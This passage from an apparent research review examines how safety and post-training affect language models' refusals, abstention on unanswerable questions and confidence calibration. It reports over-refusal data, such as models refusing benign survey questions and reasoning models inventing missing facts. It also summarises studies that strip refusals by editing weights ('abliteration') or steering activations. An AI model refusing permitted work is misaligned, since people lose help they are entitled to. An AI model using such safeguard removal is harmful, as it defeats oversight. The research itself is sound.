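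This result is decent evidence against a large spillover from this kind of safety training. The model was answering 95% of a very hard set of questions and getting about half of those wrong, so it had plenty of room to become more cautious. The result is weaker evidence about training in refusal, because a model that learns to keep talking to someone in distress and steer them toward help gets little practice at declining.

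### Refusals on survey questions

Refusal training has a much clearer effect on the topics it covers. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) asked 26 models 864 questions from the World Values Survey and the Arab Opinion Index, which had asked people in 16 Middle Eastern and North African countries the same questions. A typical prompt told the model to imagine being, say, Egyptian and pick a point on the survey's scale.

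Zahraei and colleagues sorted the questions into tiers by how likely safety training was to affect them. The benign tier has 47 questions, such as how important family is in the respondent's life. The sensitive tier has 29, on topics such as homosexuality, domestic violence, gender equality and religious tolerance. The other 788 are about values but are not direct targets of safety training. The *safety tax* is the refusal rate on sensitive questions minus the rate on benign ones.

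Accuracy here means closeness to the average human answer in the country. The normalized value alignment score, or NVAS, is

$$\mathrm{NVAS} = 1 - \frac{|\hat{y} - y_{\text{human}}|}{y_{\max} - y_{\min}}$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer, $y_{\text{human}}$ is the survey average, and the denominator is the length of the scale. If Jordanians average 3 on a scale from 1 to 4 and the model answers 2, it scores 0.67.

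Across the instruction-tuned models, the refusal rate was 23.9% on sensitive questions and 12.4% on benign ones, a safety tax of 11.5 percentage points. To see when the tax appears, Zahraei and colleagues tested OLMo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, at successive points in its training. After pretraining, *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) then trains it to favor the better answer in each pair. The last stage, *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), rewards the model only when an automatic check confirms that its answer meets the task's requirements.

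| OLMo 3 32B after | Sensitive questions refused | NVAS of the answers given |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (base) | 20.5% | 0.477 |
| SFT | 9.3% | 0.599 |
| DPO | 18.6% | 0.670 |
| RLVR | 35.7% | 0.667 |

From SFT onward, refusals nearly quadrupled, while the answers the model still gave became somewhat more accurate. Measured from the base model, refusals rose by only about three quarters, since the base model refused more often than the SFT version. This is probably because a base model often rambles without giving a rating, and the automatic judge counts that as a refusal.

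A model could also look more accurate by declining questions it finds hard. Zahraei and colleagues tested for this on the smaller OLMo 3 7B by scoring only the cases that all four versions answered. The score still rose, from 0.513 for the base model to 0.581 after DPO, so the later stages don't seem to have damaged what the model knew about these countries.

Zahraei and colleagues argue that when a model refuses, safety training is often blocking a good answer, an effect they call the *alignment veto*. For each refusal, they looked at the probability the model assigned to each point on the scale at the first token of its reply. On sensitive questions, these hidden answers scored 0.718, against 0.690 for the models' open answers. The gap is small and rests on only 29 questions. It disappeared on a wider set of 222 sensitive questions chosen by three language models, although the full spread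 of hidden answers still matched the spread of human answers better.

Their experiments on generated text are more convincing. In Tülu 3 8B, another Allen Institute model, they copied internal activations from a country the model would answer for into the same question about a country it refused. The model then answered in 42 of 48 cases. The reverse swap produced a refusal in only 7. In Llama 3.1 8B, strengthening the refusal direction, a pattern of activations tied to refusing, raised the refusal rate from 15% to 100%, and reversing it brought refusals down to zero. (At one of the settings with no refusals, though, 11 of the 20 replies failed a test for coherence.)

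It is less clear that safety data caused the rise in refusals, since neither DPO nor RLVR trains on safety examples alone. Zahraei and colleagues point to DPO as the cause, but in OLMo 3 32B, refusals rose 9 points during DPO and another 17 during RLVR, which came afterward.

The refusal counts also include some answers. When three people reread 500 replies that the judge had marked as refusals, they found a real answer in 27% of them. In some, the model said it had no data on the question and then offered an estimate, which is closer to a hedged answer than to a refusal. Correcting for this, Zahraei and colleagues lowered the average tax across all 26 models from 7.3 points to 6.2. Most of the correction came from two wordy models, including FANAR, which fell from 20.5 points to 1.9.

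Comparing refusal rates across tiers helps show how safety tuning affects harmless questions that a model is unsure about. The final OLMo 3 32B refused 36% of sensitive questions but only about 10% of benign ones, so its refusals were concentrated on the topics that safety training targets. GPT-5 refused sensitive questions 2.9 points less often than benign ones and had the highest accuracy on them. OpenAI's use of safe completions may be part of the reason, but nobody has tested that.

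### Unanswerable questions at each stage

Survey questions about values are a poor test of uncertainty, since a model may decline them for lack of an opinion. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is a better test. It draws on 20 existing and modified datasets and has more than 35,000 questions with no definite answer. Some lack a key detail, such as how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kg when its weight isn't given. Others rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, have no known answer or concern events after the model's training. The benchmark excludes requests that models should refuse for safety, so it tests only abstention.

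Their main measure is *abstention recall*, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. Asking for the dog's weight counts as abstaining, and so does giving an answer with a clear statement of uncertainty. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, judged the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

They ran the benchmark on Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute built from Meta's Llama 3.1 and released with a copy of the model from every training stage. The table lists their averages next to the safety scores from *Tulu 3* (2024), the paper describing the models. Each safety score averages six tests.

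| Model and stage | Safety score | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, base | – | 42% | 44% |
| 8B, SFT | 93.1 | 65% | 43% |
| 8B, DPO | 87.2 | 74% | 53% |
| 8B, RLVR | 85.5 | 75% | 51% |
| 70B, base | – | 50% | 49% |
| 70B, SFT | 94.4 | 70% | 57% |
| 70B, DPO | 89.0 | 79% | 67% |
| 70B, RLVR | 88.3 | 79% | 66% |

The safety score is highest after SFT, when the 8B model abstains no more than the base model did. DPO then lowers the safety score by 5 or 6 points and raises abstention recall by 10. If safety tuning strengthened a single general habit of declining to answer, we would expect both measures to move in the same direction.

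The averages don't show that Tülu's recall fell sharply during SFT on questions with missing context, like the one about the dog. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few prompts of this type. On most other kinds of questions, recall improved over SFT and DPO. Some of that improvement may come from familiarity, because Tülu's training data includes prompts from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should not simply comply with, and AbstentionBench tests on other prompts from the same collection.

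Kirichenko and colleagues were surprised to find that RLVR reduced abstention, though only by an average of two points for the 8B model and one for the 70B. They suggest that rewarding only answers a program can check may push a model toward definite answers. Kalai and colleagues made a similar argument about accuracy-only scoring.

AbstentionBench tests whether a model detects that a question can't be answered, but a model can be good at that and still guess freely at football results it hasn't learned. Kirichenko and colleagues report that most models had high precision on most datasets, meaning that when a model abstained, the question usually was unanswerable. The released models they tested were not declining large numbers of answerable questions.

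### What reasoning training does

The loss is much larger in models trained heavily in reasoning, which teaches them to write out a long chain of working before they answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two such models with the ordinary instruction-tuned models they came from. Abstention recall was 46% for DeepSeek R1 Distill 70B, against 66% for Llama 3.3 70B, and 43% for s1.1, against 71% for Qwen2.5 32B. The average loss is 24 percentage points, about a third of the original recall. Both reasoning models became more accurate on answerable questions.

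Recall fell even on math, where these models are strongest. When a problem lacked a detail, the models often made one up and solved the resulting problem. Raising s1.1's reasoning budget from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy but not its abstention, and on some datasets it abstained less. Its reasoning often expressed doubt that its final answer omitted.

Newer models have the same weakness. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth et al., 2026) compared reasoning and instruction-tuned versions from six model families, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1. It used 500 questions from AbstentionBench and 500 from a set of grade-school math problems, some with one number removed. The instruction-tuned models did better at abstaining than at answering, but that result comes from four of the six pairs. Every reasoning model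 did worse at abstaining. Some pairs are sibling versions rather than one model before and after reasoning training, so other differences in training may contribute.

The weakness depends on what the training rewards. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to detect that information was missing. They then trained four small reasoning models with a reward that penalized continuing past that point. Abstention performance rose by 14.7% on average, the reasoning became 44% shorter, and the models kept their ability to answer. OpenAI also gave GPT-5's reasoning version tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for reporting this. The GPT-5 system card reports an AbstentionBench recall of 53% for that model and 44% for its predecessor, o3. The two models differ in many other ways, so the new reward may not explain all of the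 improvement.

Reasoning models can be more cautious than other models on plain factual questions. In OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, the early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview left more questions unattempted than GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o did. OpenAI suggests that the o1 models may use their reasoning to recognize gaps in their knowledge. Missing information and missing knowledge may be different problems for a model, and training can improve how it handles one while worsening how it handles the other.

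Reasoning training is a serious confound in studies of safety tuning. If a developer adds both between two releases, the reasoning training could cancel out a real rise in abstention, or make the model seem more willing to answer for reasons unrelated to safety.

Instructions can recover some of the lost abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt (text a developer places before the user's question) that told the model to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient and to ask for clarification when a question was unclear. Both ordinary and reasoning models then abstained on more of the unanswerable questions, with no significant loss of precision. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that a prompt fixes the underlying problem, and later results support them. Tsvilodub and colleagues also told their models that information might be missing and to abstain if it was, but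 the reasoning models still did badly.

### One training mix without its safety data

None of these comparisons changes the safety data alone. For example, the SFT version of Tülu 3 was trained from its base model on about 939,000 prompts, mostly math, code, general chat and other languages. The Allen Institute came much closer in one experiment, reported in *Tulu 3*, where it repeated the 8B model's SFT stage with the same base model and data mix but without the safety datasets.

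| Test | Full mix | Without safety data |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, average of six tests | 93.1 | 74.7 |
| PopQA (factual questions) | 29.3 | 29.5 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 46.8 | 45.5 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam) | 62.1 | 62.0 |
| GSM8K (school math) | 76.2 | 76.9 |

Removing the safety data lowered the safety score by 18 points and left factual accuracy almost unchanged. The paper concludes that safety data is largely "orthogonal" to the rest of the mix. TruthfulQA fell by 1.3 points, but this is probably not a safety effect, since removing the general chat data lowered it by 1.6 points and removing a set of synthetic math, coding and instruction-following prompts raised it by 2.1.

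The PopQA result makes it unlikely that the safety data led the model to decline many factual questions at random. If it had declined 15% of them, the full-mix model would have scored more than four points below the other model, but it scored only 0.2 points below. Son and colleagues' Llama, a model of the same size, lost far more right answers on TriviaQA. Safety examples made up only about 12% of Tülu's prompts, and mixing them with so much other data may have prevented a similar loss. The Tülu paper adds that including harmless prompts that resemble ones a model should decline helped keep it from refusing safe requests.

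The experiment is good evidence about lost knowledge and indiscriminate declining, but it provides little evidence about willingness to answer when unsure. PopQA is scored only on accuracy here, so a model that replaced wrong guesses with "I don't know" would get the same score. The test also places 15 worked examples before each question, which are likely to lead the model to answer even if it would normally decline.

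About 11,000 of the 111,000 safety prompts come from CoCoNot, which includes incomplete and unanswerable questions as well as unsafe ones. If the full-mix model does abstain more, those examples could explain it without any spillover from safety refusals. The model trained without safety data still scored 74.7 on safety, so it had probably learned to refuse from another source. Many of the answers in its training data came from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which refuse harmful requests themselves.

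These problems would be fairly easy to fix. The Allen Institute has released the data and code, and training the 8B model took six hours on 32 GPUs. Someone could train one version on the full mix, one without the refusals of harmful requests, and one without the CoCoNot prompts on unanswerable questions. They could then count how many SimpleQA questions each version declines when the prompt includes no worked examples.

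## Confidence scores before and after post-training

Removing the safety data from Tülu 3's fine-tuning barely changed its factual accuracy, but that comparison did not measure confidence, which can also affect how often a model answers. Post-training as a whole tends to raise a model's confidence more than its accuracy. It is much less clear that safety data causes this, and we would not expect refusal training to make a model overconfident.

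### Two early results

The best-known evidence is a plot in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that compares GPT-4's confidence with its accuracy on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Confidence here is the probability the model gave to each of the letters A to D. The pretrained model was highly calibrated, and the post-trained model was clearly less so. The two versions did about equally well on the multiple-choice exams OpenAI gave them, so post-training had apparently changed the model's confidence much more than its knowledge.

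GPT-4's post-training used *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare replies, a *reward model* is trained to predict which ones they will prefer, and the language model is then trained further to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI also added safety prompts and an automatic grader that rewarded GPT-4 for refusing harmful requests and for answering safe ones. This ran alongside the ordinary preference training, so we can't tell from the plots which part made GPT-4's confidence scores less reliable.

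In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) examined models that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be both helpful and harmless. The models looked badly calibrated on three evaluations, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the calibration on all three.

### What a temperature can repair

A language model gives each option *i* a raw score $z_i$ and converts the scores into probabilities. The temperature *T* divides every score before the conversion:

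$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) notes that users adjust this same setting to make a chatbot's text more or less varied. With two options, a temperature of 2.5 turns a confidence of 99% into 86%, 95% into 76%, and 70% into 58%. If the answers a model gives with 95% confidence are right 76% of the time, and its other answers follow the same pattern, a single temperature of 2.5 corrects its calibration.

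Dividing every score by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of the options within a question, so the model picks the same answers and its accuracy stays the same. When each question has two options, the ranking of questions by confidence doesn't change either, so AUROC, the measure of discrimination, also stays the same.

With more options, the ranking of questions by confidence can change. Suppose a model gives its top answer 64% on one question, with 12% on each of three rivals, and 60% on another question, with nearly all the rest on a single rival. At a temperature of 2.5, the top answers get 39% and 54%. The order flips because the first answer has more rivals, and the change in temperature adds no information about which answer is right.

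If a single temperature restores calibration, post-training mostly sharpened the model's confidence uniformly, and that confidence probably still separated good answers from bad ones about as well as before. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort confidence in ways a temperature can't fix. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave some support for this in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*. They argued that the shift after RLHF varies too much for one temperature, so they predicted a separate one for each token. Their method improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks.

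### Calibration of meanings

Confidence is harder to measure on open questions than on multiple-choice ones, because a model can phrase the same answer in many ways. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 replies to each question and used a language model to group the replies that meant the same thing. They took the largest group's share of the replies as the model's confidence in that answer. A model has *semantic calibration* if these shares match its accuracy.

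In one study, researchers ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, including versions of Qwen, Mistral and Llama. The questions came from TriviaQA, SimpleQA and two sets of math problems. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, even those with under a billion weights. Many of the post-trained versions were overconfident.

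Nakkiran and colleagues propose that calibration comes from the pretraining loss, which penalizes a model for giving low probability to the text that follows. If answers that get 70% of a model's probability are right only 60% of the time, moving some of that probability elsewhere would lower the loss. Pretraining should find this easy improvement, provided the model can predict its own spread of answers before it starts writing. They prove that perfect calibration is equivalent to having no such improvements left. Their claim that pretraining finds these improvements rests on weaker proofs and on the experiments.

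Preference training and reinforcement learning use other objectives, so the theory doesn't predict calibration after them. Nakkiran and colleagues tested three related versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and the version trained only with SFT were better calibrated than the version also trained with DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated.

Writing out reasoning can also upset calibration. Base models, which had received no preference or safety training, became underconfident when they wrote out their reasoning on math problems. Comparing a base model that answers immediately with a tuned model that reasons first would therefore mix the effect of reasoning with the effect of post-training.

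### Near-certain mistakes

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) report the largest error figures in *The Alignment Paradox*. They compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the reply.

| Model | Expected calibration error | Accuracy | Wrong answers with at least 95% confidence |
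|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.097 → 0.378 | 52.3% → 41.6% | 97 → 1,366 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.042 → 0.400 | 45.9% → 37.9% | 50 → 1,768 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.018 → 0.262 | 55.3% → 45.6% | 38 → 596 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.017 → 0.264 | 57.7% → 47.6% | 56 → 560 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.066 → 0.371 | 51.0% → 43.4% | 104 → 2,061 |

Calibration error rose partly because accuracy fell, which widens the gap between confidence and accuracy even if confidence doesn't change. Llama's calibration error rose by 24 points while its accuracy fell by 10. If the tuned Llama was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence rose by only about 15 to 18 points.

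Prompt format also matters more than Huang, Li and colleagues suggest. In a separate test, they gave three tuned models the same bare prompts as the base models, without chat markers. Near-certain errors fell from 1,630 to 864 for Mistral-7B, from 924 to 378 for Qwen3-8B and from 637 to 108 for Llama-3-8B, compared with 63, 92 and 18 for the base models. The researchers conclude that the changed weights account for most of the increase over the base models, but removing the chat format eliminated about half of it for Mistral, two thirds for Qwen and 85% for Llama. Training still had a large effect, since the tuned models made 4 to 14 times as many near-certain errors as the base models on identical prompts.

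The confidence measure may explain part of the format effect. A chat model often answers in a full sentence, most of which is predictable. Suppose a one-word answer has a probability of 40%. If the model puts the same word in a sentence with seven other tokens at 99% each, the geometric mean of the token probabilities is 88%, even though the model is no surer of the answer. Kim and Kang's experiment gives another reason to distrust comparisons across formats, since changing the text before a fixed answer changed the answer's measured confidence several-fold.

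Worse discrimination between right and wrong answers would be a more serious problem than overconfidence, since adjusting the temperature can't be relied on to fix it. Huang, Li and colleagues also measured confidence by how much the meaning of repeated replies varied. The AUROC of this measure was 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for tuned ones, barely better than chance. When they resampled the tuned models' near-certain errors, the same false name came up again in 68% of cases.

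Confidence scores can still separate correct answers from incorrect ones after post-training. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B on identical data with different methods. The copy trained with reinforcement learning had an AUROC of 0.809, while the supervised copy had an AUROC of 0.879 and a calibration error of only 0.034. The training method alone can therefore make a sizable difference.

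Longer training with DPO can also worsen calibration. DPO's objective always rewards a wider gap in probability between the preferred reply and the rejected one, however wide the gap already is. When Huang, Li and colleagues ran DPO on Mistral-7B for ten passes through the same data, calibration error rose from 0.282 after the first pass to 0.410 after the tenth, and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%. Qwen3-8B did not show the same runaway widening of the gap, so DPO does not always cause it.

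### Supervised tuning in many languages

Preference training can't be the only cause of overconfidence, because supervised tuning sometimes causes it by itself. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, EACL 2026) reports on three base models tuned on instruction datasets and tested on translated multiple-choice exams, GlobalMMLU in 42 languages and MMLU-ProX in 29.

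| Model and tuning data | GlobalMMLU accuracy | GlobalMMLU calibration error | MMLU-ProX accuracy | MMLU-ProX calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, untuned | 32.6% | 0.051 | 13.7% | 0.040 |
| with OpenHermes | 37.2% | 0.317 | 25.3% | 0.171 |
| with Tülu 3 mix | 35.9% | 0.185 | 22.3% | 0.100 |
| Mistral-7B, untuned | 35.4% | 0.041 | 23.8% | 0.150 |
| with OpenHermes | 37.2% | 0.053 | 27.5% | 0.132 |
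| with Tülu 3 mix | 39.1% | 0.066 | 31.2% | 0.129 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untuned | 43.1% | 0.023 | 19.2% | 0.143 |
| with OpenHermes | 43.9% | 0.071 | 25.9% | 0.159 |
| with Tülu 3 mix | 44.0% | 0.073 | 29.6% | 0.163 |

Confidence rose more than accuracy most clearly for Llama on GlobalMMLU, where accuracy rose by less than a point while calibration error tripled. In Yoruba, which the tuning data did not include, the models became more confident without becoming more accurate. The pattern is weaker on MMLU-ProX, where Mistral's calibration improved slightly and Gemma's accuracy nearly doubled.

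These results fit the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues better than they first appear to, because the theory predicts calibration only on questions like those in the training data, and exam questions in Yoruba are very different from an English instruction dataset. By contrast, the supervised model in *Know When You're Wrong* was tested on the same kinds of tasks it was trained on, and it was well calibrated.

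The EACL study also allows a rough check on whether safety data is the main cause of overconfidence. Safety prompts make up about an eighth of the Tülu 3 mix, while OpenHermes is a general instruction collection. If safety data were the main cause, the Tülu mix should have increased overconfidence more than OpenHermes did. On GlobalMMLU, its effect was slightly larger for Mistral, about the same for Llama and much smaller for Gemma. These results don't point to safety data as the main cause, but the evidence is weak because the two datasets differ in far more than their safety content.

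For Gemma, changing the training objective but not the examples had a larger effect. *Label smoothing* trains the model toward a target that spreads a little of the probability evenly over all tokens instead of putting all of it on the next token. When Gemma was trained on OpenHermes, label smoothing cut its calibration error on GlobalMMLU from 0.317 to 0.044 and hardly changed its accuracy.

### Rewards for sounding sure

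Almost any tuning that favors one reply over others can sharpen a model's probabilities. Safety examples may contribute when developers include them, but the rest of the training data contributes too. Preference training can also teach a model to *sound* sure, which affects its wording and the confidence it states.

Reward models tend to score confident wording higher than hedged wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that a reward model from the OpenAssistant project gave plain answers an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), an overview of the subject, takes scores like these as a sign that human preference data is biased against expressions of uncertainty. Plain answers scored higher than emphatic ones, so the bias is mainly against hedging rather than in favor of emphasis.

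Newer reward models still favor answers without hedges. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them, including the leader of a standard ranking, on general knowledge, reasoning and math questions. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers. All five models preferred a wrong answer without the hedge to the same answer with it. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy in picking it over a wrong one dropped by 22.6% on average. Fein and colleagues did not train any language models on these rewards, so their results don't show how much of the bias a chatbot would pick up.

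*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared two pairs of models, each with a supervised and a preference-trained version, on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning. The models gave a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each answer. The supervised versions used a range of scores, while the preference-trained versions gave mostly high ones. The reward models also rated a reply with a high confidence score above an identical reply with a low one, whether or not the reply was good.

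Leng and colleagues then retrained the reward model, without safety data, to favor high confidence on better replies and low confidence on worse ones. After reinforcement learning with the corrected reward model, Llama3-8B's calibration error on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, was 6.4 points lower than after ordinary training, and its accuracy was 2.7 points higher. A control run used the same prompts asking for confidence but kept the old reward model, and its calibration was worse. This is good evidence that rewarding models for sounding sure causes some of the overconfidence in their stated scores.

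Right-or-wrong rewards, which ignore confidence, can also leave calibration poor. *Beyond Binary Rewards* trained OLMo-2-7B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. With a right-or-wrong reward, the model reached 61.7% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.38. Adding a penalty for misjudged confidence reduced the error to 0.09 and left accuracy almost unchanged at 61.3%. The model was already overconfident before this training, when its calibration error was 0.79 and it got only 16.4% of the questions right.

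### Hedges and refusals

Safety data could lower a model's confidence by teaching it to hedge or decline to answer. OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-4 report that models trained with RLHF can become too cautious, refusing harmless requests or hedging excessively. A model that had learned FalseReject's cautious style might write "I believe it was Weghorst" and be just as likely to be right as before.

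Extra hedging can also come from data other than safety data. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined VLFeedback, an image-based preference dataset rated by GPT-4V. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred replies contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested had the opposite bias, so whether preference training adds or removes hedges seems to depend on who or what supplied the ratings.

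Refusal wording is the route most specific to safety training. At the start of a reply, a model divides its probability between beginning an answer and beginning something like "I'm sorry" or "I don't know". If *r* is the chance that it declines and *q* is the chance of a particular answer when it doesn't, the overall chance of that answer is

$$p = (1 - r)\,q$$

Suppose a model would give a particular answer 80% of the time. If safety training adds a 30% chance of declining, the probability of that answer falls to 56%, even though the model's knowledge hasn't changed. If the chance of declining is the same for every question, the ranking of answers by confidence stays the same. If the chance is higher on questions the model doesn't know the answer to, the confidence score gets better at separating right answers from wrong ones. If it depends on alarming words in the question, the score gets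 worse at this, and rescaling with a single temperature can't correct it.

Whether an experiment would detect this effect depends on the measure. Huang, Lu and colleagues compared only the listed options in each exam question and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1, which cancels the factor of 1 − *r*. An agreement score that leaves out declined samples also hides the effect. To detect it, researchers would have to count those samples or measure the unscaled probability of the answer.

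Most of these studies found that confidence rose after post-training. If refusal training lowers confidence, it is unlikely to be the main cause of the overconfidence, but it could still be offsetting part of the increase from the rest of post-training.

### No test of safety data alone

No published experiment appears to have varied only the safety data and then measured calibration. Each study described here either changes something else too or doesn't change the safety data at all. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on human preferences and safety rewards together. Kadavath and colleagues tested a model trained to be helpful and harmless, but had no version trained only to be helpful. The paired models of Nakkiran and colleagues and of Huang, Li and colleagues differ by whole stages of post-training, and the two datasets in the EACL study have little in common. Leng and colleagues changed the reward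 for confidence, so their results are about that reward and not about refusals.

Testing more released checkpoints wouldn't solve this. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports overconfidence in a range of post-trained Llama models, including Tülu 3 after SFT, DPO and the final stage, but each of those stages trains the model on many things at once. The version of Tülu 3 that the Allen Institute trained without safety data would be far more informative, because it differs from the standard SFT version only in lacking that data.

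Outside researchers can't compare the leading commercial models with versions that lack safety training. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) describes a helpful-only model as the ideal control for measuring the drawbacks of safety training. Even a helpful-only model may not be entirely free of that training. The paper notes that developers withhold such models from the public, so it uses a substitute that anyone can make by editing an open model's weights so that it no longer refuses.

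## Models with their safety training removed

If safety tuning makes a model reluctant to answer when it is unsure, removing the tuning should make the model guess more. Researchers can test this on *helpful-only models*, which developers train to comply with every request, or on *refusal-removed models*, which anyone can make by editing the weights of an open model. Neither kind of model fully isolates the effect of safety tuning, because training a model to comply can teach it new habits and editing the weights can disturb other behavior.

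Refusal-removed and helpful-only models behave differently from safety-tuned models on harmless tasks. Refusal-removed models made more optimistic stock forecasts, scored slightly lower on questions about common misconceptions, and were better at reporting concepts that researchers had inserted into their activations. Several helpful-only models went along with users' delusions. None of these experiments measured how often a model declined to answer an ordinary question it was unsure of, so the evidence about willingness to answer is indirect.

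### Stock forecasts without refusals

The largest experiment is in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026). "Abliteration" is the popular name for editing a model's weights to remove refusals. Fafuła compared the official releases of two open models, Google's Gemma 4 26B and Alibaba's Qwen3 30B, with abliterated versions from a single publisher. On six sensitive prompts, the originals refused almost every time and the abliterated versions refused at most 17% of the time, so the edits had worked.

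Each version played the research director of an investment fund and had to predict whether a stock would rise or fall. Fafuła used 60 stocks on the Warsaw Stock Exchange and 18 weeks of material from March to July 2026. All four versions read the same analysts' briefs and the same debate between experts. Each made five forecasts per stock per week, or 5,400 forecasts per version and 21,600 in total. With each forecast, the model also gave its confidence from 0 to 1 and a one-sentence "confession" arguing against its own decision.

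Fafuła chose this task because weekly stock movements are close to a coin flip. No version could do better by knowing more, so a consistent difference between versions should reflect inclination rather than knowledge. The original models never refused any of their 10,800 forecasts, so the edit can't have released forecasts they were withholding. Fafuła therefore treats every difference as a side effect of the edit.

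| Measure | Change in Gemma 4 | Change in Qwen3 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of "up" forecasts | +12.2 points (8.5 to 16.0) | +7.4 points (5.0 to 9.7) | Preregistered |
| Mean stated confidence | −0.008 (−0.010 to −0.006) | +0.109 (0.097 to 0.120) | Exploratory |
| Doubt words per 100 words of confession | 3.68 → 2.73 | 3.46 → 1.29 | Exploratory |
| Concessive words per 100 words of confession | 0.79 → 2.18 | 1.29 → 2.28 | Exploratory |
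| Length of confession | +4.0 words | +7.4 words | Exploratory |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. Fafuła calculated them by resampling whole weeks, because forecasts made in the same week aren't independent.

*Preregistration* means writing down predictions and methods before collecting the data, which stops a researcher from choosing the most striking result afterwards. Fafuła preregistered three predictions about the refusal-removed versions: they would make more "up" forecasts, make fewer forecasts with a confidence of 0.45 or below, and use fewer words of doubt.

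Only the prediction about optimism passed its planned test. It held for both large and mid-sized companies, and in weeks when the market fell. The difference in those weeks was 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen, so that spring's rising market doesn't explain the result.

The confidence prediction failed because hardly any forecast from any version had a confidence as low as 0.45. Fafuła then tried a cutoff of 0.60, chosen after seeing the data. At that cutoff, Gemma's share of low-confidence forecasts rose from 16% to 30%, the opposite of the prediction. The prediction about doubt held in both families, but the result counts as exploratory because Fafuła drew up the list of doubt words after the run, despite having promised to set it beforehand.

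### What the forecasts say about confidence

The score counts doubt words per 100 words, so it may have fallen partly because the confessions got longer after the edit. If the original Gemma's confessions averaged 11 or 12 words, adding four words that express no doubt would account for its whole decline. Length can't explain Qwen's much larger fall, since its original confessions would have had to average only four or five words. The edited models also used more concession words, such as "although" and "despite". The combined total of doubt and concession words rose slightly for Gemma and fell for Qwen.

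After the edit, Gemma's stated confidence fell by less than one percentage point, while Qwen's rose by almost 11. Qwen's change matters more for calibration. Nearly all of the original Qwen's forecasts already had a confidence above 0.60, although no version showed any skill at predicting the market. If about half of Qwen's forecasts were right both before and after the edit, Qwen was already overconfident and became about 11 points more so.

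In repeated sampling, the five forecasts for a given stock and week agreed 91% to 95% of the time in all four versions of the models. Judged by this agreement, the edit did not change either family's confidence much, even though Qwen's stated confidence rose and Gemma's fell slightly.

The study can't show whether removing refusals changes the answer rate, because the model had to forecast either "up" or "down" every time. More "up" forecasts mean more optimism, or perhaps a general leaning towards positive answers, a possibility Fafuła raises, rather than more willingness to forecast. The same setup would have tested abstention if the model had been allowed to make no forecast.

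It is also unclear whether losing refusals caused these changes. Fafuła argues that if the edit had merely freed the models to speak more openly, both would have become more confident. This is a fair point against the simplest version of the idea, but safety tuning may also teach a model to be careful with financial advice without refusing it, and the edit could have weakened that caution directly. Any edit of similar size might also shift a model's forecasts. To check this, Fafuła would have needed a third version of each model with an equally large edit unrelated to refusal. The publisher has not fully disclosed how it made the refusal-removed versions, and the models made all their forecasts in one role, in Polish.

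### A garbled prompt

Fafuła nearly reported results from a faulty run in which the two versions of Gemma received different prompts. A chat model comes with a template, a small file that turns a conversation into the exact text the model receives, including the markers that show who is speaking. The refusal-removed Gemma came with an older template than the original Gemma. The older template wrapped the instructions in fragments of programming syntax and replaced their line breaks with codes.

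Fafuła discovered this by checking the text each model received, token by token, against the logged token counts. He threw out the run and repeated it with the original's template. On the 20 large companies, the difference in optimism was bigger in the clean run than in the faulty one.

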